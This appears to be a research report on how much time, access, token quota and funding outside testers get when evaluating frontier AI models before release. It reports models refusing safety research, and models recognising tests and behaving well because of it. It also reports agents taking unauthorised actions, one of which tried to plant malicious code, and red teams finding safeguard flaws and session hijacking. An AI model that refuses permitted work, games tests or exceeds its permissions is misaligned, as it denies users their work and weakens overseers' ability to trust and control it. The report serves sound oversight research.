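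For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, AISI had three working days, probably half of what it had with Opus 4.5. It still produced a fuller summary than it had for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic again printed it in the system card. AISI saw no sabotage on any of its tasks. The model refused safety research in 26% of interactions, down from 60% for Opus 4.5. AISI had already built tests for this question, which presumably saved a good deal of time, since a team starting from nothing could hardly have finished in three days.

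Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it picked correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests. A short test that counted only spontaneous remarks would have wrongly suggested that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

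AISI's stated limitations for Opus 4.6 go further than those for Opus 4.5. It says the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. More runs would help detect rare sabotage. Suppose AISI had watched 300 runs and seen none. It could then be about 95% confident that the rate in those scenarios was below 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A company that ran the model a million times could still see thousands of cases. Anthropic makes the same general point in the Opus 4.5 system card, noting that testing before release involves far fewer queries than the model will receive in use.

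More runs would not help catch a model that waits for the right moment to misbehave, because every run could look like a test. AISI would need more realistic scenarios, which it had already tried to create with its scaffold for Opus 4.5. On harmless tasks, models struggled to distinguish the scaffold's transcripts from real coding sessions.

### CAISI's week of biology

CAISI tested for biological weapons risks during the same two releases. It had access to Opus 4.5 for one week, which, in Anthropic's words, "included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Anthropic does not say how CAISI spent the other days, though connecting the model and writing up the results would easily fill them. Developers rarely disclose both the length of access and the time spent testing, as Anthropic did here.

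The testers assessed whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and come up with new ideas for biological threats. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources, the level at which its policy requires stronger protections. It did not publish CAISI's findings separately, and says only that red teaming by several outside parties showed some increase in risk, but not enough to require those protections.

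Two or three days is not much for this kind of work. In Anthropic's trial of the same model, experts with PhDs had four days to write a single protocol for reconstructing a virus. Participants in an earlier trial had only two days, and Anthropic says the extra time improved scores even for people working without a model. CAISI may have had several experts working in parallel, which would make up for some of the difference.

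CAISI also had one week to test Opus 4.6. It worked with other parts of the US government, this time to test whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and usable ideas "in a national security context". Anthropic's account of the test doesn't include a result or break the week down by day. The system card also includes a CAISI assessment of the model's hacking ability.

### GPT-5: finding faults and fixing them

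The institutes' work on GPT-5 in 2025 was broader in scope, and OpenAI has said only roughly how long it took. It told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release lasted more than two weeks but no more than three. If that is right, neither AISI nor CAISI had more than three weeks of continuous access, although separate periods could have added up to more.

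CAISI tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and the safeguards around them. AISI tested similar areas and also tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access for this, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The access included helpful-only versions of the model and the chain of thought of the safety monitor, a separate system that watches for dangerous requests. AISI could therefore see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one, while an ordinary tester would see only a refusal.

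It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a computer. OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its monitoring systems. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

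This kind of work proceeds in rounds, unlike a test of what a model can do. The tester finds a hole, the developer closes it, and the tester tries again. If each fix takes a day, only two or three rounds fit in a week, and a determined attacker will keep going for much longer. Burges Salmon credits AISI's results partly to "sustained engagement". NIST (2025) reported that the institutes' work had led OpenAI and Anthropic to make concrete security improvements.

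These are also the clearest cases of an institute's findings changing a product. A developer knows exactly what to repair when an institute finds a flaw in its safeguards, but if the institute finds that a model is slightly better at biology than the last one, the developer still has to decide whether that matters.

### What a government can bring

A government may be the only organisation able to test a model for nuclear weapons risks. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations itself. Since February 2024 it has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, to avoid revealing secrets. Anthropic publishes none of the results, so outsiders can't judge whether the NNSA had enough time.

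Governments can also call on several agencies at once. For the o1 test, CAISI had help on hacking from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and on biology from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. This help matters a great deal when time is short, because ten specialists can do more in three days than two can. A private tester would have to find and hire such people, and some of them could not legally share all they know.

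Developers have also let the institutes see more. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information. Access during development gives an institute time that a count of days before a release does not include.

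The drawback is secrecy. AISI published none of its biology results from either 2024 test and gave no reason, saying only that it was not publishing them at that time. Institutes have good reason to keep such findings private, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would help someone building one. But readers can conclude very little about a model if they learn only that an institute tested it for a week, with no findings or stated limits.

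Deep access also carries risks. In July 2026, after Claude Mythos 5's release, AISI tested the model's hacking ability with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. AI agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human rejected it. Anthropic accepted that both its model and the security controls had failed, paused some outside hacking tests and tightened containment. Similar tests will probably now take longer to arrange, which will use up some of the time outside testers get.

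### 2026: American testers first

Until September 2026, the public record mostly covered how many days the institutes had. It then became uncertain whether AISI would get any access to the newest American models before their release.

AISI kept its access through the summer. The US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, but AISI could still test it. AISI also tested Claude Opus 5's hacking ability on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 presents these tests alongside the company's own. Together, they showed that Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding software flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

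Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. It had given the American organisation METR 10 business days with the model, so a lack of time before the release does not explain the decision. The British Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

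A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. An American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's long record of early access, unless the US had always finished its own tests first.

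Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, though neither company confirmed it.

A rule that one government tests first leaves the other less time, even if the developer is willing to share the model with both. Suppose a developer has a model ready four weeks before release. If both institutes test it at once, as they did in 2024, each can have four weeks. If CAISI goes first and takes three, AISI has one. The institutes also couldn't compare findings while both were still testing, when they might notice and resolve a disagreement like the one over o1.

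On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four weeks later, on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Both models could therefore have had a test of the usual length, although permission to share them early does not mean that the developers did so.

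CAISI's position strengthened in May 2026, when it gained three more testing agreements. A spokesperson said that the older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The 30-day maximum in the White House's June order is more than four times the week that CAISI had with each of the two Opus models. The administration had considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to count. By August, the administration planned to review only "closed" models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

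CAISI could still have a week to test a model, but the government has other ways to gain time. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Testers can keep working on a model while only selected organisations have it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that limiting the release was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

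### Institutes in other countries

Much less is public about how much time other governments' testers get. Singapore, Japan and the EU, through its AI Office, belong to an international network of institutes with Britain and the United States. UK AISI reported that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in testing. The network has run joint exercises, mainly to improve methods. In its pilot, members tested one model on two platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, then debugged the code together and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. NIST's account of the pilot focuses on those lessons about method rather than on what the model could do.

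Shared methods could still save days in a real test if they let institutes run each other's tasks without rebuilding them, which would leave a country with a small team more of its few days for testing. The EU's 20 business days would help more directly, but developers commit to giving that time to outside testers in general, so the figure does not show how long the AI Office has had with any model.

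China also has a state tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with the academy on "general safety issues". It also said that outside testers had access to a helpful-only or base version of its models, with no limit on the number of queries, but it did not say how long they had. The British and American institutes have examined Chinese models as well. In 2026 they jointly published a preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of one model, Kimi K3, and found it was behind the leading American models.

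## How long did other outside testers have, and has the time shrunk?

Private testers other than METR have published little about how long they had to test models. The clearest dates come from Apollo Research's test of Claude Opus 4.6 and SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, both in 2026.

### Apollo gives no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. It released the model on Thursday 5 February, which left Apollo at most eight working days to test. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than the dates suggest.

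In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often wrote that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act outside tests. Apollo believed it would need substantial further experiments to learn much more about the model's alignment, and expected them to take significant time to develop. It therefore decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo co-wrote a summary, which Anthropic printed, warning readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

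More runs of the same tests would not have solved this. Even if Apollo had discarded every run in which the model mentioned a test, the model could have recognised the test in other runs without saying so. In a blackmail scenario, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and often found signs that the model had recognised the test when its transcript didn't mention one.

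Anthropic's other experiments give an idea of the work involved. Its researchers identified four patterns in the model's internal activity related to recognising a test, suppressed each one, and reran behavioural tests. Suppressing one of the four moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. In three scenarios, including the blackmail one, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Even these results are ambiguous, because noticing that a situation looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. Anthropic had already developed the method for Opus 4.5. An outside tester would need both time and access to the model's internals to do the same.

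AISI did publish findings on the same model, but it had a narrower question and ready-made tests. Its tests may also have been more realistic. The model rarely mentioned being tested in AISI's runs, while Apollo reported "high levels" of such remarks. That difference may also be because Apollo tested an early checkpoint, which could have behaved differently.

Apollo's decision seems right to me­thodical readers of such reports, since many people would have taken "no egregious misalignment" as reassurance.

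 The cost was that Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

Apollo had even less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, under a week according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo and AISI sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them on both the snapshots and the final version, according to the Future of Life Institute. This partly makes up for a short testing period, because the developer can continue the work after the tester's time runs out, but it only helps with problems the tester has already noticed.

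### SecureBio, Irregular and Microsoft

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Only six of those days were weekdays, and the period included the Easter weekend. OpenAI switched off the filter that normally blocks biological content.

GPT-5.5 was the best model or one of the best on SecureBio's static tests of expert knowledge in biology and biosecurity, and it outscored every human expert. It also did well on tasks it had to carry out as an agent, but SecureBio called those results less conclusive. The short testing window may be part of the reason, since agentic tasks take longer to set up and run than a set of questions. They are also harder to grade, regardless of how much time the tester has.

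OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended. That gave OpenAI more time to act on testers' findings than it had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when METR sent its preliminary report five days before publication.

SecureBio also tested several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version like the one METR had. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "railfree" as another name for a helpful-only model, with the guardrails around it also switched off.

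Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested whether GPT-5 could evade detection, attack simulated networks, and find and exploit software flaws. It later tested GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). No duration has been found for any of these tests, though OpenAI says no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

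The Microsoft AI Red Team spent "several weeks" testing several checkpoints of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by miclchen. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so this was not an independent test. The number of people may matter more than the number of weeks. If 70 experts each spent two days on the model, they would have done 140 days of work, as much as a team of seven could do in four weeks. A separate red team had two weeks to test GPT-5 for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model.

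### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute asks developers for the longest continuous period of access that any outside tester had before release. Developers choose one of five ranges, from less than a week to more than five weeks. The table compares their answers in the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
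| OpenAI | two to three weeks (GPT-5) | two to three weeks (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | three to five weeks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | two to three weeks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | more than five weeks (Grok 4) | did not answer the survey |
| Anthropic | no duration | no duration |
| Meta | no duration | no duration |

Developers gave these survey answers about themselves, and outsiders mostly can't check them against dates. The answers also describe the most generous case. OpenAI reported more than two weeks for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio had eight days with the same model.

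xAI reported the longest access but didn't name the testers, so nobody outside can tell what they did with the time. It did say that they had a helpful-only or base version of Grok 4. For Grok 4.1, the institute found no information about outside testing in xAI's system card.

Google didn't name its testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro either. It described them as civil society groups and companies with relevant expertise, whose work covered autonomous systems, hacking, weapons and risks to society. They chose their own methods and spent varying amounts of time on the model. Google's own experts then rated how harmful the outputs were and wrote the reports. The testers used "Preview 05-06", which Google had made public in May 2025, so some of their three to five weeks may have come after the public could use the model.

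For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its testers. The longest access fell to between two and three weeks, which was a few days to three weeks shorter than before. But Google told the institute that it considers Gemini 3.0 Pro its most recent new flagship under its safety framework, so the shorter access may reflect a smaller update rather than a change in policy.

In 2026, the institute's survey form still listed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the models it covered. OpenAI and Google wrote about their newer models in several answers, and the institute attributes the durations to the newer models, but that attribution could be wrong because the form was outdated.

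### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for evaluations that had previously taken months, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

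The people involved also described the tests as less thorough. OpenAI had said it would fine-tune models to check whether someone could adapt them for misuse, such as developing a biological weapon, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the practice of testing checkpoints instead of the version that OpenAI releases.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient and the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said there was no agreed standard for work such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI defended the shorter tests and did not dispute their length.

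Automation is a good reason to allow less time for some kinds of test, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But it helps much less with expert red teaming, or when testers have to invent a new experiment, as Apollo would have had to do for Opus 4.6.

The comparison with GPT-4 is unclear because six months may be the length of the whole testing programme, while "days" describes the time that individual testers had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the release, but it didn't say how long each of them had the model. Public figures show that METR had two to three weeks with o3, which is longer than the Financial Times account suggests but still only about a tenth of six months. Other testers may have had less.

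### The published windows side by side

The table lists every testing window for which we have a duration or a usable start date, in order of model release. Figures marked "Reported" come from secondhand accounts.

| Model and release | Tester | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | staff and outside experts | six months (reported) | whole testing period |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | unnamed | "a number of weeks" (reported) | access |
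| GPT-4o, May 2024 | outside red team | about 10 weeks (reported) | programme before release |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 13 days (reported) | access until testing ended |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 7 days (reported) | access until testing ended |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | one week | access before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | mostly one week (reported) | testing |
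| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks (reported) | testing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | unnamed | three to five weeks | longest access, survey answer |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | unnamed | more than five weeks | longest access, survey answer |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks (reported) | testing |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft AI Red Team | "several weeks" (reported) | testing |
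| GPT-5, August 2025 | prompt-injection red team | two weeks (reported) | testing |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | any outside tester | two to three weeks | longest access, survey answer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | from 7 days before release | access |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo | less than a week | time to evaluate |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | testing |
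| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week | access |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | access |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | from 12 days before release | first checkpoint |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | any outside tester | two to three weeks | longest access, survey answer |
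| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | access |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | any outside tester | two to three weeks | longest access, survey answer |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | access |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | access |

### Has the time shrunk?

Outside testers' time probably shrank a good deal between 2023 and late 2024, at least at OpenAI. GPT-4 had months of testing and GPT-4o's outside red team started about ten weeks before release, but METR had only a week with o1-preview in September 2024. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two earlier figures cover whole testing programmes, and some individual testers may have taken part for only a week.

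Since then, the published figures show no steady decline. Only METR's series is long enough to compare. METR's time rose from about one week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then settled at about two weeks. The Financial Times report came out around the low point of that series. OpenAI's survey answer didn't change between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while Google's answer fell. AISI's time with Anthropic's models also fell, to three working days for Opus 4.6, but the AISI figures cover single tests with different aims.

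Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that some recent tests had been longer, but said outside testers still had "days rather than weeks", citing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their example. That description fits Anthropic's tests of that period better than METR's work with OpenAI.

Meta named eight outside organisations that worked on Muse Spark but gave no duration for any of them. Undisclosed testing periods like these could be shorter or longer than the published ones. Developers have little reason to advertise a very short window, but testers may be more likely to mention their time when they think it was too short.

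The same amount of time can allow less testing than it used to, because newer models can do much longer tasks, which take longer to write, run and check. Two weeks in 2026 may cover less of what a model can do than one week did in early 2025. Reusing tests makes up some of the difference.

Developers also couldn't simply return to six months of testing at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A six-month test of GPT-5.5 would have finished long after its successor came out.

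Testers don't always use the access they get. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR lacked the capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer pilot.

Apollo has also moved towards longer projects. It argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while the developer uses the model internally. In November 2026 it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, evaluation and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

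Four months is longer than any single tester's published testing period, but OpenAI and Apollo soon disagreed about what Apollo could examine in that time. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The restrictions could leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

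## How many queries and how much computing may testers use?

No developer seems to have published the size of a quota it set for outside testers. Most of what developers have disclosed comes from surveys by the Future of Life Institute, which asks whether testers had no limits, higher limits than customers, the same limits as customers, or lower ones.

In the Winter 2025 edition, Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers could send more queries than customers, up to a cap per minute or per day. Z.ai reported no limits. In Summer 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta said that testers had higher limits than customers, but still had a cap. Anthropic did not answer. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of its newer model, GLM 5, before release.

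A quota that is higher than customers get, but still capped, could be a tenth higher or a hundred times higher. Google says it fits each quota to the tester's needs and the type of test. Both Google and OpenAI add that the rate can depend on what is technically feasible, presumably because few of their machines run a model before its launch. Testers don't usually report their quotas either. METR listed the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the documents that OpenAI gave it, but didn't mention a quota.

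Data retention can prevent testers from using their quota, however large, on some tasks. METR requires zero data retention for its private tasks, but OpenAI told the institute that it can't always offer this before a release. Google says it doesn't log outside testers' queries or the model's answers, though some testers agree to share them.

### How a quota uses up an access window

A tester can work out the effect of a quota with one formula. If there are N tasks, the model makes k attempts at each, each attempt uses L tokens, and the developer allows R tokens per minute, then the test takes at least

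NkL / R minutes.

A hypothetical test with 200 tasks, 5 attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt uses 10 billion tokens. At 2 million tokens per minute, it takes about 3.5 days of continuous running. At 500,000 per minute, it takes about 14 days, not counting setup or reading the results, which is as long as METR's whole evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

An agent can use ten million tokens in one run, far more than any model writes in an ordinary conversation. It reads most of these tokens rather than writing them, because the scaffold usually resends the history of the run at every step. Suppose a run has 200 steps, and at each step the model reads 40,000 tokens of history and writes 10,000, mostly reasoning. Over the whole run, it reads 8 million tokens and writes 2 million. If the developer's cap counts both, a tester can quickly use up a quota that seemed large.

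The formula assumes that every attempt uses its full allowance and that the tester uses the full quota day and night. The first assumption makes the estimate too high, because many attempts stop early when the model solves the task or gives up. The second makes it too low, because unused per-minute quota is lost, and a tester who uses the quota only half the time needs twice as many days. Restarting runs that fail for technical reasons also adds time. If a fifth of all runs fail, the estimate rises from 3.5 days to about 4.3.

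Testing several versions of a model multiplies the total again. A tester comparing an ordinary checkpoint with a helpful-only one needs 20 billion tokens instead of 10 billion.

### What parallel runs cannot speed up

A higher quota lets a tester run more attempts at once but doesn't make any single attempt faster. A model writes its tokens one after another, and each step of a task depends on the result of the previous one. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens per second, the model would take about 11 hours to write its 2 million tokens in the example above.

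Each run then uses about 15,000 tokens per minute, so a quota of 2 million per minute allows about 133 runs at a time. The 1,000 runs therefore take seven or eight batches of 11 hours each, which gives the same 3.5 days as the formula. A quota of 15 million tokens per minute would let all 1,000 run at once and finish in 11 hours, and raising it further would save no more time.

Testers who run everything at once also need many computers, since each agent needs its own sealed environment. AISI's researchers therefore gave every attempt a separate container, and some of their tasks needed specialised chips as well (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

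The 11-hour run time is most disruptive when a batch has a fault. If an engineer starts a batch in the evening and finds in the morning that a tool was misconfigured, the corrected batch takes another 11 hours. Testers can therefore often make only one round of corrections per day, whatever their quota, or about five rounds in five working days of testing. Short trial runs catch some faults early, but not those that appear only after hours of work, such as a scaffold that handles a very long history badly.

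Splitting a long run into several short ones doesn't get around this. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over many separate attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, as it does in most hacking and software tasks.

Most runs are still much shorter than 11 hours. In the main experiment of *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can control how long they work, 3,442 attempts took about 1,700 hours, or half an hour each on average. But a few of its tasks called for more than eight hours of work, and tests of the newest models increasingly depend on tasks of that length. The speed of the connection also affects how long a run takes. METR doesn't report how long agents take because the time varies so much with the company serving the model and with the setup.

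### The token limits that testers have published

METR and AISI have published some of their token limits, which have risen steeply since early 2025. The last column of the table shows the most tokens each test could have used, which is the number of attempts times the limit. Actual use was probably much lower.

| Tester and test | Attempts | Token limit per attempt | Most tokens possible |
|---|---|---|---|
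| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (April 2025) | no total given | 2 million (reported) | unknown |
| METR, o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | no total given | 16 million (reported) | unknown |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 385, without the single-step tasks | 32 million | 12.3 billion |
| AISI, hacking exercises (2026) | 5 at each of 71 tasks | 50 million | 17.8 billion |
| AISI, simulated company network (2026) | 5 at one long task | up to 100 million | 500 million |

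The increase from 2 million to 16 million happened between two reports that METR published 12 days apart. A reader found the two figures by comparing METR's documents, and a METR researcher who replied confirmed the 2 million and did not dispute the 16 million. METR originally chose 2 million because it seemed high enough not to hold any model back, and the agents it tested at the time stopped improving well before that point. The researcher acknowledged that the choice might already be out of date.

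If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance had levelled off early, the eightfold increase in token budget probably explains little of why o3 scored higher. But METR learned that performance levels off by giving models more tokens than they could use, which a tester with a tight quota may not be able to do. METR still checks after each evaluation whether the model's budget was large enough.

METR next raised the limit to 32 million tokens, its highest until then, to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The increase was partly to compensate for a connection that couldn't return several candidate answers to one request, which made METR's scaffold use more tokens for each action. For this reason, METR warns that comparing token counts directly between models can be misleading. The model made productive use of the tokens, but the benefit was modest after the first 5 million.

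The formula puts rough bounds on METR's quota for that test. If all 385 attempts had used their full 32 million tokens, the test would have taken 17 days at a quota of 500,000 tokens per minute. METR repeated its tests within about a week of hearing about the bug in the checkpoint, so either its quota was well above 500,000 tokens per minute, or most attempts stopped far short of the limit, or both. Finishing in a single day, which METR considers the theoretical minimum for its current set of tasks, would have required up to 8.6 million tokens per minute.

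AISI's figures come from a study that combined its earlier hacking tests with new experiments on other subjects. Ten models attempted the 71 hacking exercises, and five attempted the simulated network, where an agent must complete 32 steps in sequence to steal data from a protected database. Both groups included an unreleased checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied. AISI had already tested another Mythos Preview checkpoint, so it did at least some of the work on this model twice.

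With a quota of 2 million tokens per minute, AISI could use its full budget for the 71 exercises in about six days. At 500,000 per minute, it would take almost 25 days, longer than any outside tester had with GPT-5. The simulated network needs far fewer tokens. Five attempts use at most 500 million, or about four hours of quota at 2 million per minute. But a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens and has to run in sequence, so the model's speed matters much more than the quota.

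AISI ran its larger experiments on models that were already publicly available. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with five attempts per task and limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. These limits were far above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the limit was 10 million tokens instead of 1 million, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, it was 5 million instead of about 64,000. They ran each model through the full set of tasks twice, once with feedback on whether its answers were right and once without.

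One model could have used at most about 55 billion tokens in the study, which would take 19 days at 2 million tokens per minute or 76 days at 500,000. A tester could run such a study after a release, when there is no deadline, but few of the access windows on record would be long enough. This matters because the researchers found that some scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets.

The token limit per attempt in tests of unreleased models has grown from 2 million to 50 or 100 million in about a year, though the tests are not strictly comparable. A fixed quota would now cover a small fraction of the attempts it once did. Quotas may well have grown too, but without published figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have grown as fast.

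The number of attempts has changed much less than the number of tokens. METR gave each model about eight attempts per task in its first time-horizon study and now gives six. AISI gave five. Developers sometimes allow more in their own tests. Meta gave its model Muse Spark up to 30 attempts at each challenge in one set of hacking exercises, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### What free tokens are worth

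Nobody seems to have published the full cost of an outside pre-release test, so the best guide is *AgentTime*, a study of models that were already on sale. Its model access was worth about $86,000 at list prices, and rented computers added about $7,000. A set of 666 runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol, $9,000 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with OpenAI's Astra, or roughly $4.50 to $18 per run.

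At those prices, the 1,000 or so runs in one of METR's time-horizon evaluations would cost between $4,500 and $18,000. This is a rough guess, because the tasks differ and longer ones cost more. The Future of Life Institute cites work by Carlini and colleagues in which Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited software flaws, sometimes for under $50 per run. At $50 each, 1,000 runs would cost $50,000. If every attempt used its full token allowance, AISI's hacking exercises would cost about $18,000 at an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens, and about $89,000 at $5.

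A well-funded nonprofit could pay for one such round, though probably not for several rounds on every new model. *AgentTime* shows how a limited budget restricts testing. It covered only three agents from two companies because more would have cost too much. With few exceptions, it ran each task only once for each length of time it requested, so it could not separate the effect of its instructions on a single task from ordinary variation between runs. A tester looking for a rare but dangerous success needs to run each task many times.

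The tester's own computers account for about 8% of the total cost here. Tasks in which the model trains other models would raise that share, because they need expensive chips for hours at a time.

### Who pays, and what that does to independence

Developers usually provide the tokens. OpenAI told the institute that it gives API credits to all its outside testers and offers to pay them, though some decline the money. It says no payment depends on the results. Google DeepMind pays testers for their time and says payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. The institute found no statement about financial ties for Anthropic or Meta.

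Some outside testers, including METR, accept tokens from AI companies but not money. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies that have given it tokens, and on another page it adds Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

OpenAI argues that the credits are not a financial incentive, because it grants them for the evaluations and testers use them mainly for that. This defence is reasonable for credits that a tester spends on the developer's own unreleased model. Those credits are more like access than pay, since the tester can't use them to pay staff or rent and has no other way to get the model.

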